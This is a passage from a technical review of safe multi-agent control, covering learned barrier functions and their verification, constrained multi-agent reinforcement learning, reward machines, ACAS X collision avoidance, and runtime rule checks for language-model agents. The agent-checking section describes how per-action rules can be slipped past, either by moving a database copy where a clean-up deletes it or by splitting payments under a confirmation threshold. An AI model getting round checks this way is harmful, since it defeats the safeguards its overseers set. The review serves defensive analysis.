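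Zhang, Garg and Fan introduced this method in *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023). They trained with 16 agents and tested with more than 1,000. More than half of the agents still reached their goals without a collision, while the comparison methods failed completely. In the follow-up, *GCBF+* (2024), Zhang, So and colleagues trained with eight agents and tested with up to 1,024. They also proved that one graph-based barrier function can protect a team of any size if it satisfies the conditions in every possible neighbourhood.

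Both methods need a model of how the agents move. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) introduces DGPPO, which learns the barrier function and the policy together without such a model. In the paper's tests, DGPPO was about as safe as the most cautious alternatives and earned about as much reward as methods that ignored safety.

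No central shield has handled anywhere near 1,000 agents, but these methods replace a shield's guarantee with a measured success rate. A per-agent rate can make a large team look safer than it is. If each of 1,000 agents avoids collisions with probability 0.999, and failures are independent, the chance that no agent collides is about 37 per cent.

The networks can also be badly wrong. In a racing-car experiment by Feng and colleagues, a neural barrier function took 20 hours to train, and the set it classified as safe overlapped heavily with the area outside the track. Garg and colleagues report in their survey that shields guarantee safety in both theory and practice, while learned certificates do so only in theory because the assumptions behind them often fail to hold.

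### Checking a learned certificate

A learned barrier function is a proof only if a program verifies that the network satisfies the conditions at every state, including those between the training samples. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output max(0,z) for an input z, so each unit is either off (output 0) or on (output z). For a fixed combination of on and off units, the network is a linear function and easy to check. But m units have up to 2^m combinations, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

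Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking such networks is NP-complete. Their proof encodes logical puzzles as networks. For example, if x₁, x₂ and x₃ are each 0 or 1, the expression

1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

equals 1 if at least one of them is 1, and otherwise equals 0. A network can combine many such expressions, so a fast method for finding an input that produces a given output would also solve the puzzles quickly. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

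As with safety games, this describes the hardest cases. Katz and colleagues' program avoids most of the combinations by deciding whether a unit is on or off only when necessary. They used it on networks with 300 ReLU units that give advice for aircraft collision avoidance. Later programs, such as alpha-beta-CROWN, can handle image-recognition networks with millions of parameters, but those checks typically cover only tiny changes to a single image, which leave most units fixed as on or off.

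The program must check a barrier function over the whole range of states, where many more ReLU units can switch on or off. It must also verify the condition on dh/dt, which involves the network's gradient and the agents' motion. DeepReach networks are harder still to verify because they use sine functions instead of ReLU units, so they do not break down into linear pieces.

Verifiers often divide the input range into boxes and check each one separately. For a graph-based barrier function, the inputs describe one agent's neighbourhood, so their number does not depend on the size of the team. But six neighbours with four variables each give 24 inputs, and dividing each input into ten intervals would produce 10²⁴ boxes. A good verifier splits boxes only where its bounds are too loose and may need far fewer, but in the worst case the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of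 neighbours.

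## Experiments in which teams learn with constraints or temporal-logic tasks

Constrained learning doesn't need a safety game or a barrier function, and in practice neural networks replace the tables and linear programs that grow with the number of joint states. Each training step then takes polynomial time, and one method has run with 1,000 agents. How well these results apply to a crowded warehouse depends on how strongly the agents in each experiment affected one another.

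### Updating one agent at a time

Most experiments build on two algorithms from Gu and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021), MACPO and the primal-dual method MAPPO-Lagrangian. In both, every agent has its own policy network, and the agents update their networks in turn, each taking into account the new policies of the agents that updated before it. If two robots at a crossing updated at the same moment, both might learn to go first. When they update in turn, the second robot can respond to the first one's change.

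In MACPO, agent i looks for the change Δθᵢ to its network's parameters that solves

maximise gᵢ · Δθᵢ

subject to Cᵢ + bᵢ · Δθᵢ ≤ dᵢ and ½ Δθᵢ · HᵢΔθᵢ ≤ δ.

Here gᵢ is the rate at which the expected reward changes with each parameter, bᵢ is the same for the expected cost, Cᵢ is the current expected cost and dᵢ is its limit. The last condition keeps the new policy close to the old one, because gᵢ and bᵢ are accurate only for small changes. If no permitted change meets the cost limit, MACPO takes a step that only reduces the cost, as *SafeDiSTL* (2026) explains. The matrix Hᵢ has a row and a column for every parameter, so a network with 10,000 parameters has a matrix with 100 million entries. Programs avoid storing it but still need repeated calculations to approximate its effect.

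MAPPO-Lagrangian does not use this matrix. Each agent trains on the reward minus λ times the cost, and the algorithm limits how far the probability of any action can change in one update. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that MAPPO-Lagrangian takes less computing time than MACPO on most hard tasks.

An agent's own observations often don't reveal whether its move helped the team. Both algorithms therefore also train a critic, a network that takes the joint state as input and estimates future reward and cost. The agents use the critic only during training, and afterwards each acts on its own policy.

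The critic is the main reason training slows down and needs more memory as the team grows. If each agent contributes 20 numbers to the joint state, the critic has 200 inputs for ten agents and 2,000 for a hundred. If it also makes a separate estimate for every agent, it processes 100 times as many numbers for a team ten times as large. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, say that training work for central critics grows at least quadratically. Updating agents in turn also adds one step per agent to every round, and these steps cannot run in parallel.

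This growth is far slower than that of a central shield, but it applies only to the computation per training step. The number of joint states still grows exponentially with the number of agents, so a critic can succeed with a limited number of samples only if what it learns in some joint states carries over to the others.

The theory behind MACPO guarantees that every round of updates improves the reward and keeps the expected cost within its limit. The project page for the later journal version, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Control*, describes both algorithms as approximations to this theoretical procedure. According to *SafeDiSTL*, individual runs may violate the constraint because of sampling errors and the simplified form of the update.

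Both algorithms now serve mainly as baselines. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues list eight agents as the largest team in the original experiments. For three other methods that also allow agents to affect one another's movements, they list between five and twenty agents. In many of the standard tests, the agents control different joints of a single simulated robot. For example, four agents may each control two joints of a four-legged robot and incur a cost when it runs too fast. These agents interact strongly, but they never enter or leave one another's surroundings as warehouse robots do.

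### A limit of zero

Primal-dual methods work worst when the limit is zero collisions, which is the limit a robot team usually needs. The number of collisions can never fall below zero, so the penalty weight λ can only rise or stay the same. Large values of λ produce large, unstable changes to the policies.

Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, found that the published code for MAPPO-Lagrangian in effect avoids the problem by hardly changing λ. Its step size is 10⁻⁷, so 10,000 updates with one violation each would raise λ by only 0.001, and the result depends on λ's initial value. In their tests, agents that started with λ = 1 often broke the safety rule, while agents that started with λ = 5 were safer but did the task badly. In a corridor task, the λ = 5 agents ignored their goals.

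Their own method, Def-MARL, replaces the penalty with a target. Let J(π) be the cost of doing the task, such as the time it takes, and let h(π) be positive if the policy ever breaks the safety rule. The method looks for the smallest target z for which some policy satisfies

max{ h(π), J(π) − z } ≤ 0.

This is the epigraph form of the problem. Suppose a robot has two routes. One takes 8 seconds but passes 0.2 metres too close to another robot, and the other takes 10 seconds and leaves 0.1 metres to spare. For a target z of 9 seconds, the maximum is 0.2 for the first route and 1 for the second, so neither meets the condition. The smallest target that works is 10 seconds, with the second route. Because z is subtracted from J instead of multiplying anything, a large z doesn't inflate the updates.

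The networks learn a policy that covers a range of targets. During execution, each agent searches for the smallest target at which it predicts it will stay safe. In theory, the agents then share these targets and the team adopts the largest. Zhang and colleagues left out this sharing step in their main tests and found that omitting it made little difference.

Def-MARL was nearly as safe as the most cautious baselines and performed its tasks nearly as well as the least cautious. It still needs a central critic, and GPU memory limited training to 16 agents. The policies can be used with larger teams because they use graph networks like those of the learned barrier functions. Policies trained with eight agents were tested on one task with up to 512. On average, 99.5 per cent of the agents stayed safe throughout a run, so two or three of the 512 did not.

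The researchers kept the number of agents per unit of area constant in this test, so the 512 agents covered a larger area but each had no more neighbours. The result shows that a larger team can use a learned skill over a larger area, but not that the agents could cope with more crowding.

Adding a margin to Def-MARL can make it safer by requiring agents to stay some distance inside the predicted safe region. The table shows the margin's effect on a task with three agents.

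| Safety margin | Agents that stayed safe | Task cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | 96.5% | 0.108 |
| 0.4 | 98.6% | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.127 |

The last row gives a measured rate, not a guarantee. The paper's standard test trains a team three times and runs each trained team from 32 starting points, so a team of three produces 288 individual agent runs. With a true failure rate of 1 per cent, about one such test in eighteen would still show no failures, even if all the runs were independent.

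The researchers also flew the policies on small drones. Three drones passed through a narrow corridor and reached their goals in all 16 trials, and a test with seven drones also had a 100 per cent success rate. A conventional planner that controlled all three drones together never completed the task, because it moved only the drone nearest to the goals. It failed because the optimisation problem was difficult, not because of collisions.

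The epigraph form also has uses outside safety. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses it to keep agents' exploration from lowering the team's reward, so its results don't measure violations of a safety rule.

### Neighbours and pairs

Another way to scale is to remove the central critic, which Def-MARL keeps, and let each agent learn from a small part of the team. Zhang et al. (2024), in *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent a policy that depends only on agents within κ links of it in a network. They prove that updating the policies one agent at a time can still improve the reward and meet the constraints, and then approximate this procedure with a version of MAPPO-Lagrangian.

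The amount of computation depends on the size of a neighbourhood instead of the whole team, but it can still grow exponentially with the number of robots in the neighbourhood. In a line of robots with five actions each, the robot at the centre and those within two links of it form a neighbourhood of five, which has 3,125 joint actions. In a square grid, the same neighbourhood has 13 robots and about 1.2 billion joint actions. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues report that the experiments stopped at 12 agents.

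A coordination graph considers agents only in pairs. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) uses one shared network to estimate, for each pair, the future reward and the future safety score of every combination of the two agents' actions. Ten agents form 45 pairs. If each agent has five actions, there are 45 tables of 25 entries, compared with 9.8 million joint actions for the whole team.

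The agents still have to choose actions that suit all their pairs at once, which they do by passing messages. For each of its possible actions, an agent learns from each partner how well that partner could respond, given that partner's other pairs. After several rounds, every agent picks the action with the highest total. This finds the best joint action if the links between agents form a tree. If every agent is linked to every other, three agents are enough to form a loop, and the result is only approximate.

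Teams of 3, 4, 6 and 10 agents had to spread out over an equal number of targets without overlapping. The experiments varied λ after training instead of fixing a limit. With three agents and moderate values of λ, the team covered 70 to 82 per cent of the targets at safety levels of 93 to 99 per cent, which was more than any baseline covered at the same level of safety. Safety became worse again at very large values of λ, because agents that dodged one predicted collision ran into others.

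The test with ten agents is less crowded than the number suggests, because the researchers shrank the agents in teams of more than four to keep their total area the same. In that test, this makes the area in which two given agents overlap 60 per cent smaller. One baseline without constraints reached similar coverage with ten agents, although its results varied more.

The method assumes that each agent's movement depends only on its own state and action, so agents affect one another only through rewards and costs. Its proof also reuses the single-agent result that there is no duality gap. However, the crate game in the theory of constrained learning meets the proof's stated conditions and has a duality gap when the robots randomise independently. The Lagrange multiplier can therefore converge to its optimal value while the team's policy remains suboptimal.

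### One thousand agents with a shared price

The largest constrained experiment assumes still less interaction. In it, buildings with solar panels and batteries draw power from one grid. The goal is to keep each building's electricity costs low, but the average total consumption of all N buildings must stay below a limit c.

For any fixed price λ on grid use, the problem splits into N separate problems, one for each building. Each building maximises its own reward minus λ times its own consumption, and the other buildings' actions don't affect its options. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues trained policies that take λ as an additional input, so a building can respond to any price without further training. They needed only two policies because there were two types of building, one with twice the demand of the other. Training took 26.7 minutes on a 16-core processor, whether the policies later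 controlled seven buildings or 1,000.

The buildings have to find the right price while the system is running. Each keeps its own copy, λᵢ, and updates it from its grid consumption uᵢ:

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + α(uᵢ − c/N)).

It then moves its price towards the average of its neighbours' prices. Without this averaging, every building tried to keep to an equal share c/N, which the buildings with double demand couldn't do. Their prices rose to the maximum the program allowed, and the group met the limit only by putting off more and more of its demand. With averaging, buildings with low demand leave more of the shared limit for the others.

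In all ten runs with seven buildings, the group met the limit. It paid less than 0.2 per cent more than with a central controller that knew the total consumption at every step. When the researchers trained policies with fixed prices instead of adjusting the price during use, only 7 of 414 combinations met the limit without letting postponed demand grow.

In tests with 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 buildings, the method's running time grew in proportion to the number of buildings, and the prices still converged. This is good evidence that a large group can share a budget by exchanging a single number with neighbours.

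The buildings share only a limit on a sum, and none of them can block another's path, so this experiment is not evidence about dense interaction. A collision cost cannot be written as a sum of terms that each depend on only one robot's position. Suppose two robots can each be in cell A or cell B, and the cost is 1 when they are in the same cell and 0 otherwise. The costs of (A,A) and (B,B) add up to 2, while those of (A,B) and (B,A) add up to 0. If the cost were a sum of one term for each robot, the two totals would be equal, because both would contain the same four terms.

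The paper excludes robots that navigate a shared workspace. The method's limit applies to a long-run average, so the group may exceed it temporarily, which an electricity grid can often tolerate. In a warehouse, the method could share out charging power among 1,000 robots, but a separate system would have to keep them from colliding.

### Learning inside a simulated world

For agents that do interact strongly, researchers have instead reduced the number of samples. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) train a world model, a network that learns to predict what happens next and the resulting cost. The agents then practise mostly in short sequences of events that the model generates. The method, CA-MAMBA, still sets the penalty weight from the cost of real episodes. This mattered because the model underestimated the cost in 17 of 18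 runs, by about a third in the two settings for which the paper gives a figure.

The main test uses battles in the computer game StarCraft, in which each unit on one side is an agent and the constraint limits the number of units lost. It covers 12 battles with two limits each, for a total of 24 cases. After 100,000 steps of real play, CA-MAMBA had lost fewer units than both MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 23 cases and won more often than both in 22. In the median case, MAPPO-Lagrangian needed ten to twenty times as many steps to catch up.

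CA-MAMBA needs fewer real environment steps but doesn't save computing time. In a battle with eight marines on each side, it took 16.3 hours to run 100,000 steps on one graphics processor. MAPPO-Lagrangian took 6.3 hours for a million steps and 33.4 hours for five million, so it could complete two million in about 13 hours. When MAPPO-Lagrangian had fifty times as many steps as CA-MAMBA, it did better on both measures in 18 of the 24 cases. A world model is therefore most useful where real steps are slow or dangerous. MACPO was faster than both methods in this battle, at 2.5 hours for a million steps, so the earlier ranking by speed depends on the task and the program.

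Meeting the limit was harder for CA-MAMBA than using fewer steps. It missed the limit of zero losses in all 12 battles and met 5 of the 12 looser limits. In the battle with eight marines, the results depended heavily on the weight given to cost.

| Weight on cost | Average cost (maximum 8) | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Learned, reaching 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

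With a weight of 5, the marines learned to avoid the fight. The cost also counts survivors if enemies remain at the end, so avoiding the fight was as bad as losing every unit. A moderate weight improved both measures, because units that survive can keep fighting. But even with the best weight, the marines averaged nearly two losses, above the limit of zero.

Shmueli and Shperberg also derive a bound on how far the real cost can exceed the cost in the world model. The model's error for the team is at most the sum of one error per agent, plus a term for events that affect several agents together. With their settings, the bound becomes useless once this total passes 0.16. For a team of eight, the error per agent can therefore average at most 0.02, and the limit is lower for larger teams. Shmueli and Shperberg could not show that their model was that accurate.

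They state that their results do not guarantee that every episode stays within the limit, and that a system that cannot tolerate a single violation would also need a shield. CA-MAMBA was not necessarily safer during learning. With a four-legged robot controlled by two agents, it built up more constraint cost above the limit in its first million steps than MACPO did, although it ended below the limit.

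### Temporal-logic tasks for teams

A reward machine is an automaton that gives a reward when the task advances or is complete. Unlike a cost limit, it can express the order in which a team has to do things. Reward machines are difficult to use with teams because the machine may have to keep track of every agent.

Suppose ten robots, each with 100 possible positions, must all meet at the dock and then each go to its own shelf. The team's machine has to record which robots are at the dock before the meeting, and which have reached their shelves after it. Each record has 2¹⁰ possibilities, so the machine has about 2,000 states, and a central learner would have to combine these with 10²⁰ joint positions. A single robot's part of the task needs only four states ("on the way", "waiting at the dock", "everyone has met" and "at the shelf"). If the robot has five moves, it has 4 × 100 × 5 = 2,000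 values to learn.

Neary, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show when such a division is valid. They derive one small machine per agent from the team's machine and check that the small machines, run together, behave exactly like the original. Each agent then learns its part alone, while a program simulates the signals it would get from the others, such as "everyone has met". After training, the agents must exchange these signals themselves.

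The experiments used small grid worlds and included a meeting task with ten agents and a task in which three agents press buttons to open the way for one another. Agents that learned their parts of the task separately found a successful team policy about ten times as fast as a central learner. The speedup again depends on agents not affecting one another's movements except through the shared events. For example, ten robots that each learn alone to reach the same dock never learn to avoid colliding in front of it. The work of checking the division can also grow exponentially with the number of machines, since ten machines with four states each have up to about a million combined states.

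The separate results give only loose bounds on the team's probability of success. If agent i completes its part with probability pᵢ, the team succeeds with probability at least p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1) and at most the smallest pᵢ. Ten agents that each succeed 99 per cent of the time therefore succeed together at least 90 per cent of the time. If each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the lower bound is zero.

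The algorithm in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hammond, Abate and colleagues, 2021) does not require the task to split. It accepts several LTL formulas and several agents, and adds the state of each formula's automaton to the state the agents learn from. This is more general, but five formulas with four automaton states each multiply the number of joint states by 4⁵, or 1,024. The paper proves that learning converges in the long run, but as with single agents, this does not establish how many samples are enough. It describes its experiments as preliminary.

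Both methods require new training for each new task. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the automaton to the policy network as an input, so that one set of policies can carry out many tasks. The agents learned, for example, to press a button that unlocks a door and to hold the door open for a teammate. They can also use their estimates of success to decide who takes which task. Using the automaton as an input spreads the training computation over many tasks, but the team still trains together, and the learned policies usually come with no guarantee of always completing a task.

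## Systems in use

Large airliners carry a system, currently TCAS, that detects an impending collision and tells the pilots to climb or descend. TCAS follows hand-written rules. Its planned successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a table that engineers compute in advance from a Markov decision process. The calculation is almost the same as the one for a probabilistic shield. However, ACAS X does not shield a learning agent, because nothing learns in flight and the pilots carry out the advice. The developers have described publicly what they had to leave out to keep the table small.

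### Computing the table

The airliner version advises only on vertical movement. *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) describes its state with five variables: the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until the two aircraft are horizontally close, and the state of the current advice and the pilots' response to it. The paper divides these variables into 31, 25, 25, 41 and 19 values, which gives about 15 million states.

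Each undesirable event has a cost. A near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, costs 1. Issuing an alert costs 0.0025, and reversing earlier advice costs 0.008. With k steps left, the lowest expected cost from state s is

Jₖ(s) = minₐ [ C(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) · Jₖ₋₁(s′) ],

where C(s,a) is the immediate cost and J₀ is 0. The program works backwards from the moment of the potential collision and stores the expected cost of every piece of advice in every state. In flight, the system reads the costs for the current situation once a second and picks the advice with the lowest. Radar and transponder data are imprecise, so it averages the costs over several likely states.

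A probabilistic shield uses the same recursion to compute risk alone. ACAS X also penalizes disturbing the pilots, which makes the result more like a penalty in the reward than a limit. Ignoring later penalties, an alert is worth issuing only if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than 1 in 400. Engineers had to find suitable weights by trial, which took 15 months according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025).

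Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) report in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that computing the table, which is about 300 megabytes, took about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer. It was this quick because the model is small, representing horizontal positions, speeds and headings only through the time until the aircraft are close. Asmar and Kochenderfer explain that modelling horizontal movement directly would have added several variables, more than memory and processors allowed.

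### A table too large for the aircraft

Drones often climb and descend more slowly than airliners, so the drone version, ACAS Xu, also advises turns. The table for turns needs the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft are vertically close, and the previous advice. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that this table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers made it 180 times smaller by removing states in regions where the costs vary smoothly, but it still had 120 million states with five costs each, which took up more than two gigabytes.

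An ordinary laptop could hold a table of that size, but certified aircraft computers could not, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues estimated that a table would have to be smaller than 120 megabytes to run on existing equipment. The obstacle was memory on the vehicle, a limit that hardly appears in experiments on grid worlds.

The researchers' solution was a 2.4-megabyte neural network that estimates the costs. A small error in a cost can change which advice looks best, and a network trained in the usual way gave the same advice as the table in only 72 to 74 per cent of the states where the table advised a turn. When the researchers put a heavier penalty on errors that changed the ranking, this rose to between 90 and 94 per cent. In millions of simulated encounters, the final network did better than the table on most measures, partly because it smoothed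 out jumps between neighbouring grid points.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for a different set of networks, the small ones that Reluplex was built to verify. It compares five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of states where the table advised no manoeuvre, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of states where it advised a turn. Four of the ten safety properties proposed for the Reluplex networks failed on at least one of the original tables, although some of these had held on the networks tested.

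The same paper stores the tables as binary decision diagrams, which many synthesis programs use to represent sets of states. This reduced each of the five tables from 944 megabytes to less than 3 without changing the advice in any state. However, the diagrams store only the best advice and not the costs, which is enough for one other aircraft, but the method for handling several needs the costs. Boniol and colleagues estimate that including them would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams substantially larger.

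### When a third aircraft appears

Ideally, the table would cover all nearby aircraft together. Asmar and Kochenderfer say that each additional aircraft would add at least three variables. If these are its relative altitude, its vertical speed and the time until it is close, on the same grid as before, each additional aircraft multiplies the number of states by 31 × 25 × 41, or 31,775. The estimates below start from ten minutes and 300 megabytes and assume that time and size grow in proportion to the number of states.

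| Other aircraft | States | Computing time, one thread | Table size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10⁷ | 10 minutes | 300 megabytes |
| 2 | 4.8 × 10¹¹ | 7 months | 10 terabytes |
| 3 | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 19,000 years | 300 petabytes |

A large computing cluster could probably complete the computation in the second row in about a day, but no airliner's collision-avoidance unit could store the resulting table. The third row is too large for the cluster to compute or the unit to store.

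ACAS X instead uses the table for one aircraft several times. It looks up the cost of each piece of advice against each intruder separately and then combines the results. Asmar and Kochenderfer compare two ways of doing this with an invented example:

| | No alert | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost against intruder 1 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Cost against intruder 2 | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Sum | 28 | 11 | 15 |
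| Larger of the two | 15 | 11 | 8 |

Adding the costs favours climbing, which avoids intruder 2 but may lead to a conflict with intruder 1. Minimising the larger cost favours descending, which is tolerable against both. Adding also tends to delay alerts, because it counts the cost of an alert once per intruder even though the pilots hear only one. According to Katz, Moss and colleagues, ACAS X uses the worst-case rule, which minimises the largest cost. The number of lookups grows linearly with the number of intruders.

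### What the combination loses

Each cost in the table is based on the aircraft doing whatever is best against that one intruder from then on. Checking intruders separately can therefore miss a trap, as it can with the ghosts in the Pac-Man shield. With one intruder above and another below, the costs for the first are based on descending later and those for the second on climbing later, but the aircraft can't do both.

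The combined logic also never alerts earlier than the single-intruder logic would. If the best choice against each intruder alone is to wait, the aircraft waits, even if it needs to start climbing or descending now to pass above or below both. The developers patched some of these cases by hand, adding advice to level off so that an aircraft can fly between two others. They estimated the cost of this advice from the existing table. In simulation, the advice sometimes kept an aircraft level when an intruder without any collision-avoidance system was already at almost the same altitude. When one of three aircraft was equipped, forbidding level-offs in that situation cut the risk from 7.2 to 4.1 per cent of what it would be without a system.

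Equipped aircraft must also avoid choosing the same direction. They exchange short messages such as "do not climb", and if their choices conflict, the choice of the aircraft with the lower identification number stands. As in the line of cars with promises in a fixed order, a ranking replaces a joint decision, but the aircraft send their messages during the encounter. The scheme works very well for two aircraft. In half a million simulated encounters, each run once with each aircraft ranked first, near collisions happened 0.33 per cent as often with the full scheme as with no collision avoidance system, and 4.9 per cent as often when the aircraft used the system without coordinating. The developers had earlier tried a joint model of both aircraft, but its benefit was small and simpler schemes did better.

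The next table shows how much of the improvement over TCAS remains with three aircraft. Each figure is a risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

| Simulated encounter | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, both equipped | 0.0088 | 0.0033 | 63% |
| Three aircraft, all equipped | 0.084 | 0.072 | 14% |
| Three aircraft, two equipped | 0.117 | 0.106 | 9% |
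| Three aircraft, one equipped | 0.130 | 0.104 | 20% |

Both systems leave far more of the risk in place with three aircraft than with two. Combining costs cannot explain all of the difference, because the two-aircraft and three-aircraft encounters came from different statistical models and three aircraft are harder to separate whatever the method. How much it explains is unknown, because measuring that would require the joint table that is too large to use. The row for encounters with two of three aircraft equipped shows a specific weakness. ACAS X caused 43 per cent more near collisions than TCAS did in encounters that would otherwise have ended safely, many of them when an aircraft avoided its equipped neighbour by moving towards the unequipped one. ACAS X was still safer overall because it prevented more of the near collisions that would have happened without either system.

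### Flights and simulations

All these risk figures come from simulation. Katz, Moss and colleagues report that, during development of the airliner version, engineers flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests, and airline pilots later used the system across the United States for nine months. The flights revealed problems with alerts and tracking and helped engineers check the simulators. Engineers could not use the flights to measure how often the system prevents a collision, because the scripts kept the aircraft safely apart and real near collisions are rare.

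Rare events are also hard to measure by simulation. If one encounter in a billion ends in a near collision, estimating that rate reliably takes billions of random encounters. The developers therefore simulate dangerous encounters more often than they occur in reality and correct the estimate afterwards. They also use a program trained by reinforcement learning to search for the most likely ways the system could fail.

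Formal proofs cover less of the system. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) reports that existing probabilistic verification tools were inadequate for ACAS X and presents a custom framework. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) proves that under stated conditions an aircraft always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision, but its models contain only two aircraft.

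A pairwise method is good enough for aviation because most encounters involve only one intruder. Flight planning and air traffic control keep aircraft apart, and collision avoidance is the last layer of protection. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *TCAS Multiple Threat Encounter Analysis* (2009) found in radar records that encounters with several aircraft were more frequent than expected, though still rarer than those with one. Asmar and Kochenderfer tested three aircraft and left larger groups to later work. In a warehouse with fifty robots, encounters among four or five could happen every minute, so the success of ACAS X is little evidence that pairwise tables would be good enough there.

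There is also little evidence from routine service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's equipment standard for the airliner version of ACAS X took effect in February 2020. More than three years later, Maggard reported for the agency in *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023) that the agency had received no applications and granted no certifications under this standard, and that European rules did not yet allow the system. An article by the International Federation of Airworthiness describes ACAS X as having arrived in US airspace, but the published safety figures still come from development.

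### Pumps and ponds

Engineers have also applied computed safe strategies to industrial plant. *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds* (2021) uses Uppaal Stratego, a program that computes strategies for systems whose behaviour depends on timing and chance. As in shielding, the program first drops the probabilities and computes a safe strategy for the resulting game. It then restores the probabilities and uses reinforcement learning to find the best behaviour that the safe strategy permits.

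Another test case is an oil pump, the subject of a 2009 industrial case study cited in *Optimal and Robust Controller Synthesis* (2018). Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues computed a shield for a model of a single pump. This shows that the method can handle a problem from industry, but it was not a field trial.

Neither example tests how the computation grows with the number of agents. The game treats everything under control as one player, so ten linked ponds with ten gates would form a single joint state, and the game would grow as a central shield does.

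### Checking the actions of language-model agents

Developers of large language model agents that write code, use websites or make payments have turned to a kind of protection that needs much less computation. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a small language for rules that a program enforces while the agent runs. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, if the agent tries to make a payment (the trigger) above a set amount (the condition), the program asks the user to confirm it (the response). The framework covers agents that run code, agents with a simulated or physical body, and self-driving vehicles.

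Such a check needs no model of the environment. When the agent proposes an action, the program finds the rules with a matching trigger and evaluates their conditions. With 100 rules, it evaluates at most 100 conditions per action, however many states the environment has. With ten agents, it evaluates at most 1,000 per round, whereas a safety game would have to consider the agents' joint actions. The delay depends mostly on the response. Comparing two numbers takes almost no time, but one response in *AgentSpec* has the agent re-examine what it has done, which requires another run of the language model, and waiting for a user can take minutes.

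The check takes little computation because it considers only the present action. Suppose a rule forbids deleting the last copy of a database. An agent moves that copy to a temporary folder, which no rule forbids, and a scheduled clean-up outside the agent's control empties the folder overnight. A shield with a model of the clean-up would block the move, because the backward pass would show that the copy could then be lost no matter what the agent did next. A rule could also block the move, but only if its author had anticipated that the copy could be lost this way.

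Looking ahead matters less for an agent that writes emails than for a self-driving car at speed, because the email agent can usually wait and the car cannot. It also mattered less for the grid-world agents that could always stop.

Checks on single actions can also miss harm that several agents cause together. If payments above $1,000 need confirmation, ten agents can each pay $900 from the same account without triggering the rule. A shared running total would fix this with little extra computation, but the agents' checkers would have to communicate, and someone would have to anticipate the problem. The domains in *AgentSpec* vary the task of a single agent, so success across them would not show that its rules can prevent harm caused by several agents together.

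### Projects that leave no record

Systems in use are a biased sample, because companies that don't use a shield rarely publish why. A company might have estimated the computation for a central shield for twenty robots and given up, never considered a shield, or tried to build one and found that nobody could write down the safety rule. Any of these could explain why few large teams in service have shields.

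The developers of ACAS X, unusually, recorded what they rejected and why. They ruled out a joint table for several intruders, a full model of horizontal movement, and decentralised models in which each aircraft has its own observations, because these required too much computation. Limited computing power also delayed the whole approach for decades. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that even the ten-minute calculation was not feasible when TCAS was developed, so its engineers wrote the rules by hand.

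## Surveys, and obstacles other than computing time

Companies seldom publish their reasons for not using a shield, so the closest substitute is the list of obstacles researchers give in reviews of the field. All the main reviews mention scaling or the computation required, but none treats this as the only obstacle, and few measurements support the claim that it is one.

### What the reviews say about computing cost

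*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists three drawbacks of shields: they need a correct model, they can slow learning down, and a realistic model may have too many states. The review relies on earlier work for the last point, and its own demonstrations use small grids with one learner. Kushwaha and colleagues write that the joint action space grows exponentially with the number of agents, which follows from simple arithmetic, but they don't measure the team size at which this becomes prohibitive. Their five open problems are learning without a single violation, acting on partial information, keeping a team safe without a central controller, competing goals, and environments or teams that change. Computing time is not on the list. Garg and colleagues give one scaling result for shields computed from automata, which is that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues went from two agents to four by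 dividing the map.

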